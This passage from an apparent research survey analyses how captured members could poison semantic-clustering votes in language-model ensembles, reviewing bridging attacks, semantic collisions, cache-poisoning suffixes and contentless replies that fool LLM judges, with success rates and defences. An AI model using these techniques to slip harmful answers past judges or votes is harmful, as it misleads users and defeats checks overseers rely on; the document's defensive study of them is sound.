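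Finding the grouping with the least disagreement is computationally hard in general. *Spectral Robustness for Correlation Clustering Reconstruction in Semi-Adversarial Models* (Chierichetti, Panconesi and colleagues, 2021) cites a fast method that comes within a factor of 2.06 of the minimum. That would be enough to rule out the poisoner's grouping in the two worked examples, where the best grouping has four disagreements and the poisoner's has 20.

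### Random errors and chosen errors

Research on noisy verdicts gives some reason for optimism about larger ensembles. In *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, Liu (2025) objects that Kuhn and colleagues' rule depends on the order of the answers, and uses all the pairwise verdicts together. The method assumes a fixed probability that two answers with the same meaning are judged to match, and another for two answers with different meanings. It then uses spectral clustering to find groups from the main patterns in the table of verdicts. If the groups are balanced and their number is known, the error in the estimated spread of meanings shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of answers.

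A poisoner chooses the text of the poisoned answer, so the verdicts on it may all favour the same false grouping instead of erring at random. Chierichetti and colleagues therefore add an adversary who can reverse some of the verdicts. If the adversary acts before the random noise, spectral clustering can still put nearly all items in the right groups, as long as the share of verdicts the adversary changes shrinks towards zero as the collection grows. If the adversary acts after seeing the noise, spectral clustering tolerates fewer changes, and a slower method based on semidefinite programming does better.

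A few captured members control only a small share of the verdicts. If 10 of 500 members are captured, about 4% of the 124,750 pairs include at least one of them. But the theorem describes what happens as the number of items grows without limit, so it gives no safe number of captured members for an ensemble of 500. It also assumes a fixed number of groups of nearly equal size. Such a vote has no clear leader, so misplacing a few answers could change the result.

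### When a few points overturn a clustering

*Clustering Oligarchies* (Ackerman, Ben-David and colleagues, 2013) studies how much a small set of added points can change the grouping of the rest. It calls such a set an oligarchy. It compares the grouping of the original points with and without the added ones, and counts the pairs that are together in one grouping but apart in the other. The original set is δ-robust if the share of such pairs is at most δ. A share of 0 means the added points changed nothing, and a share of 1 means every pair changed.

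Two further definitions describe how clear the original groups are. A grouping is α-separable if every distance between points in different groups is more than α times every distance between points in the same group. It is β-balanced if no group contains more than a fraction β of the points. Ackerman and colleagues also limit all distances to at most 1, because otherwise a single point far enough away can disrupt every method they study. Distances between embeddings scaled to unit length are also bounded.

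Their positive result concerns k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of groups so as to minimise the squared distances to the group centres, and two related methods. For *g* groups, *n* original points and *m* added ones, they prove that

δ ≤ (4*p*/α^*p*) × (1 + 2^*p* *m*/(*n* *s*^*p*)) + 2*g*β²,

where *s* is the largest distance within a group, and *p* is 2 for k-means and 1 for the others. The first part becomes small when the groups are far apart and the added points are few. With 20 equal groups, the last part is 0.1, so few pairs can change.

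But the formula guarantees nothing for a typical vote. If the leading answer has at least half of the votes, β is at least one half, and the last part alone is at least *g*/2. With two or more groups, this is 1 or more, which allows every pair to change. The theorem suits data with many groups of similar size rather than a vote with a clear winner, where one group is large.

Linkage methods do much worse in this analysis. Ackerman and colleagues show that, for single, complete and average linkage, *g* − 1 added points can destroy a grouping of any size, however well separated its groups are. Suppose a system must always form three groups, and the honest answers fall into clear groups of 12, 7 and 4. Two captured members submit texts that are far from the honest answers and from each other. A linkage method puts each of these texts in its own group, which leaves all 23 honest answers together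 in the third.

This attack works only because the number of groups is fixed. With a fixed similarity cutoff, the two unrelated texts would each form their own group and leave the other groups unchanged. The version of average linkage that resisted both worked examples used a cutoff, so this attack would not work on it. Liu's method needs the number of groups, or an estimate of it, in advance, so it may also be vulnerable to unrelated answers.

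Even with k-means, robustness depends on how the software implements it. The usual procedure starts from provisional centres and improves them step by step. Ackerman and colleagues prove a similar robustness result for this procedure when the starting points are random and it is repeated enough times. If the software instead chooses starting points as far apart as possible, a few distant outliers can again take up most of the groups.

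### Bridging attacks on real data

Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013), in *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, tested bridges on single linkage, a method security researchers often use to sort malicious software into families. The attacker knew all the data and added one point at a time, each halfway between two neighbouring groups.

Biggio, Rieck and colleagues then attacked Malheur, an open-source tool that groups malicious programs by their behaviour, in *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (2014). The attacker could not place points anywhere, because each one had to come from a working program. The attack could add actions to a program but not remove any.

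| Data | Added points, share of total | Groups before | Groups after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points in two dimensions | 20% | 4 | about 7 to 14 |
| Malicious software, by network traffic | 5% | about 9 | about 20 to 25 |
| Handwritten digits | 1% | 3 | 100 |
| Malicious software, by behaviour (Malheur) | 2% | 40 | 5 |
| Malicious software, by behaviour (Malheur) | 5% | 40 | 1 |

With the digits, adding two images to almost a thousand (0.2%) raised the number of groups from 3 to 100, the most the experiment allowed. One captured member of an ensemble of 25 is 4% of the vote, so a poisoner could realistically control the share that these attacks needed.

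The first three rows show groups breaking apart, although the attacker was building bridges between them. This is probably because the experiment chose a new cutoff after every added point to stay as close as possible to the original grouping. When a bridge brought two groups closer together, a stricter cutoff could keep them apart, but it also broke them into many pieces. In the Malheur experiments, the researchers set the cutoff beforehand on separate data, and the groups merged. A voting system with a fixed cutoff should behave more like Malheur, but one that adjusts its cutoff to the answers it receives could have its groups split or merged.

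Points placed at random disrupted the artificial data but had no effect on the digits or the malicious software, because each point formed its own group. The bridges worked less well on a second, more recent collection given to Malheur. Many ended up too far from the groups they were supposed to connect, perhaps because the programs had fewer features for the attacker to change.

A poisoner has a similar problem with text. They can calculate the point halfway between two embeddings but still have to find a sentence whose embedding is at that point. With an entailment model, there is no halfway point to calculate, so they have to search for wording that gets the verdicts they need. Biggio, Pillai and colleagues suggest that methods based on averages might resist poisoning better than single linkage. They did not test this, though it agrees with the worked examples.

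### How often verdicts break transitivity

Older tests of entailment models found serious inconsistencies. Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui (*Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality*, 2021) trained models on two simple kinds of inference and tested them on combinations of the two. For example, "Someone realized that a boy was playing a guitar" implies that a boy was playing a guitar, which in turn implies that a kid was playing a guitar. A model that has learned both steps should accept that the first sentence implies the last.

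BERT, then a widely used language model, got 100% of these cases right when both steps were valid. When the first step was valid but the second was not, it correctly rejected the combined inference only 8.9% of the time, compared with 98.8% for people. Its answers seem to have depended only on the form of the first step.

This failure matters for bridges because the models accept entailments that don't hold. Yanaka and colleagues also tested models trained only on MNLI, the dataset used to train Kuhn and colleagues' entailment model. These models predicted entailment for more than 60% of the natural examples, although it held for only a quarter. They tended to accept a conclusion when all its words appeared in the premise. A two-way test catches some of these errors because the reverse inference must also pass, and current models are much stronger than BERT. We therefore can't infer much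 from this experiment about how often a present-day clusterer would fail.

More recent studies test language models that judge which of two answers is better. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) looked for preference cycles and for cases where a judge rates A equal to B and B equal to C, but not A equal to C. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, 15.22% of the small sets of answers they checked contained one of these inconsistencies, and most of the inconsistencies came from ties. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites another study that attributes 85–90% of such violations to ties.

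These figures don't give an error rate for clusterers, because two answers can tie in quality without meaning the same thing. Wang and colleagues' standard procedure also records a tie whenever the judge changes its verdict after the two answers swap places, so some ties only reflect unstable judgements. Two-way entailment instead treats a disagreement between the two directions as a non-match.

The comparison is still useful because a judgement of equality has the same logical structure in both cases. Differences too small to notice individually can add up to a noticeable one. Wang and colleagues reduced the inconsistency to 4.40% by using the judge's probabilities to break ties. A clusterer can use probabilities too, but it can't remove most of the ties, because a tie is the "same" verdict that lets two answers share a group.

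It is unclear whether better judges will solve the problem. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found fewer violations with GPT-4o than with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. But asking a judge to write out its reasoning before comparing two answers produced more violations, even though it made the verdicts more accurate. The study cited in *Pair Difficulty Matters* found that judges' consistency did not rise steadily with their capability.

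*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measures inconsistency by the smallest number of preferences that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. Similarly, the minimum disagreement in correlation clustering is the smallest number of verdicts about whether two answers mean the same thing that would have to change to produce a consistent grouping. A defender could calculate this number for each vote and distrust the result when it is high, although honest errors would also raise it. In the split example, one poisoned answer raises it from 0 to 4.

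## How often are honest answers wrongly split or merged without an attack?

A poisoner has less work to do if the clusterer already divides the honest votes. In one comparison, the better clusterers disagreed with a human annotator on roughly one in six pairs of short answers. Extra detail can also lead a clusterer to put answers that agree into different groups. These measurements come from ordinary language models, usually one model answering the same question many times. The members of a partition ensemble train on different data and may vary more in their wording, so clusterers could make more errors on their answers.

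### What a wrong split costs

Suppose 15 members vote, and twelve give the right answer while three agree on a wrong one. The margin is 9, so the vote withstands four captured members. If the clusterer wrongly splits the twelve right answers into groups of 7 and 5, the larger group leads the wrong answer by 4, and the vote withstands only one captured member.

| Captured members | Right to wrong, no split | Right to wrong, after the split |
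|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 to 3 | 7 and 5 to 3 |
| 1 | 11 to 4 | 6 and 5 to 4 |
| 2 | 10 to 5 | 5 and 5 to 5 |
| 3 | 9 to 6 | 5 and 4 to 6 |
| 4 | 8 to 7 | 4 and 4 to 7 |
| 5 | 7 to 8 | 4 and 3 to 8 |

The poisoner needs to capture three members instead of five to win outright. Capturing a member changes the margin by two, while losing a vote to a split changes it by one, so the poisoner needs about one fewer member for every two votes lost.

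The split weakens the certificate more than it affects the vote. The system counts the two correct groups as rivals, so the group of 5 becomes the runner-up. The resulting margin of 2 is too small to certify the result against even one captured member. A validity certificate against the wrong answer would still hold with one captured member, provided the defender had specified that answer in advance.

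### Agreement with human groupings

*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* compared several clusterers with one human annotator, who sorted the same answers by meaning. A language model wrote 131 questions with more than one correct short answer, such as a request to name a piece by Beethoven, and GPT-4o-mini answered each question 100 times.

They used three scores, each equal to 1 for a perfect match. Pairwise agreement is the share of answer pairs that the clusterer and the annotator both group together or both keep apart. The Fowlkes–Mallows index ignores pairs that both keep apart. It multiplies the share of the clusterer's grouped pairs that the annotator also grouped by the share of the annotator's grouped pairs that the clusterer also grouped, then takes the square root. Normalised mutual information measures how well an answer's group in one grouping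 predicts its group in the other.

The table shows results for questions where the annotator found more than one meaning. The embedding methods group answers that are linked by a chain of close neighbours, and the radius is the largest distance (one minus the cosine) at which two answers count as close.

| Clusterer | Pairwise agreement | Fowlkes–Mallows | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment, GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
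| Two-way entailment, small entailment model | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, radius 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Embeddings, no fixed radius | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

The wide radius shows why a single score can mislead. Suppose 80 of 100 answers mean one thing and 20 mean another, and a clusterer puts all 100 in one group. That grouping is useless for a vote, but its pairwise agreement is 0.68 and its Fowlkes–Mallows index is 0.82. Only the mutual information, which is 0, shows the failure.

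None of the three scores distinguishes wrong splits from wrong merges. Questions for which the annotator found only one meaning should isolate wrong splits, because every pair of answers belongs together and any disagreement with the annotator is a wrong split. On these questions, the small entailment model agreed with the annotator on 89% of pairs and GPT-4o-mini on 80%, which implies that they wrongly split 11% and 20% of pairs.

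These percentages count pairs of answers, so they overstate the share of votes lost. If 6 of 100 answers leave the main group, 564 of the 4,950 pairs are split, or 11%. If 11 answers leave, 20% of the pairs are split. In an ensemble of 25, losing 6% to 11% of the votes would mean losing one to three, which has about the same effect as one captured member. But these rates are averages, and the group can still break up completely on a few questions.

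The figures for single-meaning questions are also hard to reconcile. A wider radius joins more answers, which should help when all the answers share one meaning. Yet the embedding method's mutual information fell from 0.65 to 0.25 as the radius grew. The estimates of 11% and 20% are therefore rough at best.

### Wrong merges between short answers

In *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026), eight models answered 2,000 short factual questions, and a small entailment model compared 297,463 pairs of answers and merged 9,812 of them as equivalent. Chejarla checked a random sample of 200 merged pairs by hand and judged 175 acceptable, 9 debatable and 16 clearly wrong. Ten of the 16 were pairs of unrelated or merely similar names, such as "bagpuss" and "casper" or "kiwano" and "kiwi".

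Of the 200 merged pairs in the sample, 8% were clearly wrong, though with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 13%. The model merged only about 3% of the pairs it compared, so roughly one comparison in 400 produced a clearly wrong merge. But a question whose answers come in ten different wordings involves 45 comparisons, so if the errors were evenly spread, about one such question in nine would contain a clearly wrong merge.

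Chejarla also tested whether comparing meanings with entailment detected wrong answers better than exact matching after removing capitals, punctuation and articles. Entailment made every method that relies on agreement slightly worse. The chance of rating a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one fell by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points. For answers this short, the votes that entailment recovered apparently didn't make up for its mistakes.

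Chejarla expects a larger entailment model to avoid most of the wrong merges. The audit had only one rater, and it gives no rate for wrong splits because it did not cover the pairs that the model left apart.

A clusterer's groups can also contradict its own pairwise test of whether two answers match. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues counted these contradictions in sets of five short answers to TriviaQA questions, grouped with Kuhn and colleagues' greedy rule. They found about 3 contradictory pairs per 100 questions with one model's answers and about 4 with another's. In most of these pairs, the test matched the two answers but the rule put them in different groups.

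This supports Kuhn and colleagues' remark that failures of transitivity cause little trouble in practice, at least for five answers. But five answers form only 10 pairs, and 25 form 300. If the rate per pair stayed the same, a vote among 25 members would contain about one contradiction on average. The count also doesn't measure accuracy, because a test that always gave the same wrong verdict would produce no contradictions.

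### Answers with added detail

Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, describe a much worse failure. They asked a model for the capital of Australia several times and grouped the answers by two-way entailment. Nearly all of the answers named Canberra, but several added invented details, such as a wrong region, a false history or made-up statistics. The measured spread of meanings was near its maximum, as if hardly any two answers agreed. If honest votes were split this way, two captured members that submitted the same wrong city could win.

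The entailment model made no mistake here, because "Canberra" doesn't imply the invented history and so the two answers are not strictly equivalent. A more accurate model would separate them more reliably. Long answers give members more chances to differ in this way. Xu and Ounis found that honest rationales also spread widely in embedding space.

Pishehvar and colleagues solved the problem by extracting a number or the last sentence from each answer and grouping the answers by that part alone. An extractor can pick the wrong part if the answer comes before the last sentence. A voting system that uses an extractor should also return only the extracted text, because the other members' votes don't support the rest.

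Pishehvar and colleagues found that the input format also caused wrong splits. Like Kuhn and colleagues, they had used a fixed template that put the question before each answer. This lowered the entailment scores even for nearly identical answers, probably because the model had never seen this format in training. They got better results without the template, although Kuhn and colleagues' format had agreed well with human labels. A defender therefore needs to test the exact input format and entailment model together. Pishehvar and colleagues report both causes of wrong splits as debugging notes and don't measure how often they occur.

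### Vague answers

Vague answers are split off for the same reason as answers with added detail. In the earlier vote of 12 for "Elizabeth I", 10 for "Elizabeth II" and 3 for "Queen Elizabeth", a strict two-way test puts the three vague answers in their own group. If those three answers refer to Elizabeth I, the split reduces the margin from 5 to 2 and the certified budget from two captured members to none.

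Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues keep the one-way entailment from the specific answer to the vague one instead of discarding it. Their method merges answers only if they entail each other, directly or through a loop of entailments. It treats the vague answer as evidence for a set of possible meanings and divides its probability equally among them. In their example, "queen elizabeth" has a probability of 0.1, so 0.05 goes to Elizabeth II and 0.05 to any other Queen Elizabeth.

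They use this to measure uncertainty, but it could also work for voting. If each vague answer gave half a vote to each queen, Elizabeth I would lead by 13.5 to 11.5. The vague answers could no longer merge the two groups, but the margin would still be 2. Recovering the full margin of 5 requires a way to tell from the question which queen the vague answers refer to.

A looser rule can recover those votes, but matching is then no longer transitive. Chejarla's rule for dates accepts any month or day where one is missing, so "2000" matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, which do not match each other. Chejarla compares every other answer with one fixed answer and so avoids having to form groups. That works when the system has already chosen which answer to check, but the purpose of a vote is to choose the answer.

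### Changes of wording

Rewording a sentence can change the label an entailment model gives it, even when the rewording adds no detail. Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024), in *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, tested six entailment models from around 2020, including the type that Kuhn and colleagues used. For each sentence pair that a model had labelled correctly, they generated five rewordings of the second sentence. For example, "Sweat built up upon his face" might become "The sweat had built up on his face". They kept a rewording only if the same model labelled it and the original as implying each other. Two people checked 100 rewordings and accepted 99% as equivalent.

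On MNLI, the training dataset, at least one of the five rewordings changed the verdict for 12.9% of the pairs. On two other datasets, the figure was 23.7%. Arakelyan and colleagues call these percentages losses of performance, but these percentages differ from ordinary drops in accuracy because they include every pair for which even one of the five rewordings changed the verdict. The share of individual rewordings that changed the verdict could be as low as a fifth of each figure, or 2.6% and 4.7%.

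When the model originally predicted entailment, each of these failures also violates transitivity. The model predicts that the first sentence entails the second and that the second is equivalent to its rewording, but not that the first entails the rewording. Ordinary paraphrases produced these inconsistencies, and the previous section's attacks depend on similar ones. The experiment tested only one direction of entailment, so it doesn't give an error rate for the two-way test.

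Newer judges are not clearly better at grouping. In the 2025 comparison with human groupings, GPT-4o-mini scored higher than the small entailment model on mutual information but about the same on the other two measures.

### Vote splitting and clones

Election theorists have long studied how similar candidates divide their supporters. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) builds on independence of clones, a condition that Tideman proposed in 1987. Two candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. A voting rule meets the condition if removing one clone never changes the outcome, except that the other clone wins if the removed one had won.

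Plurality voting, in which each voter names one candidate and the one with the most votes wins, fails this condition. Suppose 12 members give the right answer but are split into groups of 7 and 5, while 8 agree on a wrong answer, which wins. If the smaller right group were not a candidate, its 5 members would vote for the larger one, which would win 12 to 8.

Some other rules, such as instant run-off voting, are also independent of clones. In instant run-off, every voter ranks the candidates, and the rule repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices and passes those votes to each voter's next choice. Here it would eliminate the group of 5 and pass its votes to the group of 7. Ghitu and Wicker's run-off between the two leading answers would also choose a right answer here. But if the right answers fell into four groups of 3 and two wrong answers had 5 and 4 votes, both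 of its finalists would be wrong. Instant run-off would still choose a right answer if the twelve members who gave right answers ranked all the right wordings above the wrong ones.

Unfortunately, the condition applies only to perfect clones. Delemazure proves that no reasonable rule extends it to near-clones, which all but a small share of voters rank next to each other. The proof needs only three candidates. With 501 voters, the rankings are:

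| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | A | B | C |
| 250 | C | B | A |
| 1 | A | C | B |

B and C are perfect clones, and A and B are next to each other in every ranking but one. Suppose a voting rule is independent of near-clones and follows the majority when only two candidates remain.

- If A wins, removing A should make B the winner, but C beats B by 251 to 250.
- If B wins, removing B should make C the winner, but A beats C by 251 to 250.
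- If C wins, removing C should make B the winner, but A beats B by 251 to 250.

No winner is possible, so no such rule exists. The argument still holds with more voters, as the one exception becomes an arbitrarily small share of the total. Delemazure also tried a weaker condition, under which the outcome has to stay the same after the removal of only one of the two near-clones. With four or more candidates, instant run-off and two other well-known clone-independent rules fail this weaker condition too.

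A single captured member can turn perfect clones into near-clones by ranking another answer between them, so switching to a clone-independent rule is not enough to certify a vote. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection to using such rules to choose among AI-written statements. It calls clone independence brittle because similar statements that voters don't rank identically can still have a large effect.

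Still, the example with 501 voters depends on a majority of one. Delemazure examined Scottish local elections, figure-skating scores and small deliberation groups, and found that removing a near-clone changed the result less often the closer it was to a perfect clone. Ranked voting would probably reduce the damage from accidental splits. But it would also require every honest member to read the poisoner's text to rank it, and that text could contain instructions meant to influence the ranking.

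### Splitting wrong answers and splitting right ones

Li and Li (2026) prove in *From Discovery to Decision* that merging different wrong answers can never help the right one in a plurality vote. The merged group has at least as many votes as each answer in it, and the right answer's count stays the same, so a right answer that beats the merged group would also have beaten each of those wrong answers separately. The proof assumes that the merged group does at least as well in ties as each answer in it.

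Spreading the wrong votes over more answers can greatly help the right answer. Li and Li consider 16 responses, each with a 30% chance of being right, a 60% chance of giving one particular wrong answer and a 10% chance of giving no answer. If ties count as losses, the right answer wins only 7.4% of the time, because it gets 4.8 votes on average and the wrong answer gets 9.6. If the same 60% is spread evenly over 32 different wrong answers, each gets 0.3 votes on average, and the right answer wins 88.7% of the time.

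They saw a similar effect in an experiment in which a model had to sort sixteen words. Shuffling the words differently for each response raised the accuracy of the vote by 21.1 percentage points for one model. Its individual responses were about as accurate as before, but fewer of the mistakes were identical.

By the same reasoning, splitting the right answer can only help a poisoner, because if the largest fragment of the right answer still wins, the undivided group would have won too. Swapping the labels in Li and Li's calculation gives the size of the poisoner's gain. Suppose 60% of responses are right and 30% give one wrong answer, which loses ties.

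| | Right answer wins | Wrong answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers stay together | 92.6% | 7.4% |
| Right answers split into 32 equal groups | 11.3% | 88.7% |

When the right answer is split into 32 equal groups, the wrong answer goes from almost always losing to usually winning, even though each response is still twice as likely to be right as wrong and the poisoner has captured no voters. That split is extreme, but two equal groups are enough to make a big difference. The wrong answer is then as likely as each half of the right one, and it wins a little less than a third of the time.

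A strict clusterer splits both right and wrong answers, and without an attack the two effects can partly cancel. Suppose the 12 right answers split into 7 and 5, and 8 honest mistakes with the same meaning split into 4 and 4. The right answer wins 7 to 4, so the clusterer seems harmless in an ordinary accuracy test. But captured members can all submit the same string, which no reasonable clusterer will split. If they cast the 8 wrong votes, the wrong answer wins 8 to 7.

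## Can an attacker write an answer that is grouped with the honest ones?

A clusterer that sorts honest answers well may still put a malicious answer in their group, because the poisoner can search for a text that the pairwise test misjudges. Researchers have written such texts against embedding models and against language models that judge whether two answers are equivalent. Nobody appears to have tried the same attack on two-way entailment in a vote. Once a malicious text is in the winning group, the honest votes count towards it, and whether the user sees it depends on how the system chooses its reply.

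### Three ways into the group

Suppose the honest members answer a question about mild burns with "Cool the burn under running water". A malicious answer could enter their group in three ways:

- It could be a semantic collision, a text with an unrelated meaning that the model nevertheless scores as a match.
- It could repeat the true answer and add something harmful, such as "Cool the burn under running water, then rub in butter", a folk remedy that can make the injury worse.
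- It could be vague enough to match several groups, like "Give the burn the usual first aid".

A strict two-way test should keep the answer that adds butter out of the honest group. That answer entails the shorter one, which mentions only water, but the reverse direction is neutral because nothing in the shorter answer implies butter. Looser tests let the butter answer or the vague answer into the group, even if the entailment model makes no mistakes.

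| The new answer joins if | Harmful addition | Vague answer |
|---|---|---|
| each answer entails the other | rejected | rejected |
| it entails the honest answer | accepted | rejected |
| the honest answer entails it | rejected | accepted |
| neither contradicts the other | accepted | accepted |

A language model judge applies the standard in its prompt, and many prompts are lenient. The prompt in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) permits extra details as long as they don't change or contradict the answer, which would admit the butter. *SAGE-QA* (2026) uses a graded scale on which an answer with a meaningful addition scores between 0.80 and 0.94, so a clusterer would exclude the butter at a threshold of 0.95 but admit it at 0.8. The judge in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) ignores expressions of doubt, and one of its examples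 treats "I doubt she married Bill Clinton" as equivalent to "Bill Clinton". Under that rule, a poisoner could cast doubt on the correct advice and still have the answer counted as support for it.

These prompts were reasonable for scoring ordinary models without penalizing their style. Leniency helps a voting system for the same reason, since a strict test splits off honest answers with added detail. But an honest answer with a useful extra sentence has the same logical relation to the short answer as the one with the butter, so no test based on entailment alone can accept the first and reject the second.

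A strict test can also cover only part of an answer. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) groups answers by two-way entailment, but in some runs it cuts each pair to 100 tokens in total, shortening the longer answer first. If the honest answer takes 20 tokens, the entailment model receives fewer than 80 tokens of the other one. A poisoner could fill those tokens by repeating the honest advice and put the advice about butter after the cut.

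### Mistakes on ordinary answers

Judges sometimes accept harmful or empty additions even when there is no attack. In *LazyMem* (2026), three annotators found that a judge had passed answers with the right entity but a wrong date or quantity, apparently because the keywords overlapped. *RUMBA* (2026) sorted two judges' mistakes by hand. Accepting answers with too much information made up 10% of the first judge's mistakes and 3% of the second's. The second judge more often accepted plainly wrong answers, which made up 22% of its mistakes.

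A judge can also accept vague answers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge agreed with human graders 88% of the time on questions about Korean statutes, but it often accepted generic answers that left out a necessary name, such as the Ministry of National Defense.

However, Min and colleagues inspected the groups formed by their two-way entailment method and found no systematic tendency to put contradictory answers together. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) tested deliberate attempts to deceive the judge. Two models wrote padded replies, replies that hedged between several possible answers, and replies that began with the correct answer and then contradicted it. Four models, including those two, then compared each reply with a reference answer. With few exceptions, the manipulated replies scored lower than ordinary ones.

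Khatore and colleagues also found that judges were harder to fool when they had to answer yes or no. On a set of difficult science questions, hedging turned a rejection into an acceptance at most 9.4% of the time. With graded scores, it raised the score on up to 48.9% of questions, counting even the smallest rise. The results are reassuring about casual manipulation, but the judges were prompted to be strict, the writers followed the same fixed instructions for every question, and an open contradiction is easier to notice than a harmful addition that contradicts nothing.

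### Semantic collisions

Song, Rush and Shmatikov showed in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (2020) that deliberate search is far more effective. They assumed an attacker with full access to the model, including its parameters. Their method represents a candidate text as adjustable numbers, shifts those numbers to raise the model's similarity score, and converts the result back into words. Repeating this produces a text that is unrelated to the target but scores as a match.

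On pairs of questions from Quora, the model classified these collisions as paraphrases with 97% confidence on average. Most were gibberish, but a collision can also contain an advertisement. The one for a question about whether cannabis oil cures cancer began with an offer to pay off a mortgage.

Gibberish is easy to filter out because a language model assigns it a very low probability, so Song and colleagues wrote a second version of the attack that also favours fluent text. It succeeded on 89% of the Quora questions and 99% of the sentences in another collection. A filter strict enough to remove 90% of these fluent collisions would also have removed 21% of the genuine Quora questions and 95% of the genuine sentences from the other collection.

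They suggested two more defences without testing them: training the model on collisions, and using a classifier that recognises machine-generated text. The classifier is no use in a voting ensemble because every honest answer is machine-generated too.

In 2020, keeping the model secret would have helped. Between 39% and 65% of the collisions also worked on a second model built from the same pretrained model, but none worked on a model with a different origin. But clusterers tend to use well-known public models. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* uses DeBERTa-large-MNLI, which anyone can download, so it is realistic to assume that a poisoner who guesses the right model has full access to it.

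Song and colleagues attacked models that give a single similarity score. A two-way entailment test is probably harder to attack, because the same text has to pass in both directions and, under some grouping rules, match several honest wordings. The closest result is for fact-checking models, which decide whether evidence supports a claim. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes attacks that apply to most inputs and make these models much less accurate. This suggests that entailment models have similar weaknesses, but it doesn't show that a poisoner can get a chosen message past a two-way test.

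### Newer attacks on embeddings

Attackers no longer need access to the target's embedding model. The clearest evidence comes from semantic caches, which store past questions with their answers and reuse an answer when a new question has a similar embedding. A cache can use the same cosine threshold as a clusterer, though it compares questions instead of answers.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, added short endings to malicious requests to move their embeddings close to that of an innocent question. They searched for the endings on a public embedding model and used the hidden target only to confirm promising candidates. The cache then returned the planted response for 83% of the innocent questions. The rate was 78% on Amazon's caching service and 87% on Microsoft's.

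They also tested endings designed for one embedding model on another. These succeeded 50% to 87% of the time, compared with 92% to 94% on the original model. By contrast, Song and colleagues failed to transfer attacks between unrelated models, though the two experiments used different kinds of model. Adding a secret random string to every text before embedding it lowered the success rate by at most 21 percentage points.

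The content of the colliding text hardly matters. *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)* (2026) creates meaningless strings whose embeddings reproduce that of a normal search query. A centre-based vote has no special protection against such strings, since one could lie near the middle of the honest answers.

In *Similarity Is Not Validity*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing a true text with a harmful addition. Each malicious cache entry rewords the target question and adds something that makes the language model answer wrongly. They compared three kinds of addition: an injected instruction with an optimised ending, an incorrect answer in a fixed template, and a fluent rewrite that blends the wrong answer into the question. They set every defence to reject about 5% of valid matches.

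| | Optimised ending | Template | Fluent rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success with no defence | 92% | 80% | 30% |
| Blocked by a stricter cosine threshold | 96% | 37% | 24% |
| Blocked by a language-model judge | 100% | 70% | 72% |
| Blocked by checking deletions | 98% | 96% | 82% |

Without a defence, the fluent rewrites succeeded least often, but they were the hardest to block. Raising the threshold stopped fewer than a quarter of them, because the addition greatly changes the question's meaning but barely changes its embedding.

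The last row is Zhang, Yao and colleagues' own defence. It deletes parts of the stored question and checks whether what remains is more similar to the incoming question. Deleting a malicious addition increases the similarity, whereas deleting part of a faithful paraphrase usually reduces it. A clusterer could run the same test on answers, and deleting the butter should bring the malicious answer closer to the honest ones.

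But deleting honest extra detail would have the same effect. In the cache, deletions alone wrongly flagged 48% to 94% of valid matches that contained a harmless instruction such as "please answer this question". A second check reduced this to between 6% and 13% by testing whether the deleted words had influenced the stored answer. A vote compares answers directly, so there is no further text to run the second check on.

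Success rates like these depend on someone judging correctly what the texts mean. Zhang, Yao and colleagues used a language model to decide whether a cached answer was malicious. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two attacks that swap words for synonyms and are meant to preserve meaning. On a scale where 4 means that a reader agrees the meaning is unchanged, people gave the altered texts average scores of 3.3 and 2.7. When Morris and colleagues tightened the limits on one attack to match human judgement, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. A poisoner instead wants to change the meaning without changing the model's verdict, but testing that attack requires human readers just as much.

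### Language models that judge equivalence

A language model can recognize gibberish, but it can also wrongly accept a reply that has no content. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave language-model judges a question, the correct answer and one of ten replies with no content, such as a colon, a blank space or "Thought process:", and asked whether the reply matched the correct answer. The table shows how often several judges accepted these replies, first on average over five sets of questions and then for the worst combination of reply and set.

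| Judge | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 81% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 54% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12% | 58% |
| o1 | 6% | 37% |
| Small model retrained against such replies | 0.1% | 3% |

An empty reply gives a user no bad advice, but in a clusterer, any reply that matches every answer can join groups that should be separate. Attackers can also attach strings with this effect to other text. Gupta and Joshi report that adding realistic tokens to a response produced false acceptances in 28% to 58% of cases with Llama-based judges, but in at most 23% with judges based on Qwen or Gemma. When an attacker searched each judge's output for the most effective tokens, the rate exceeded 90% on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. This result is best read as an upper limit.

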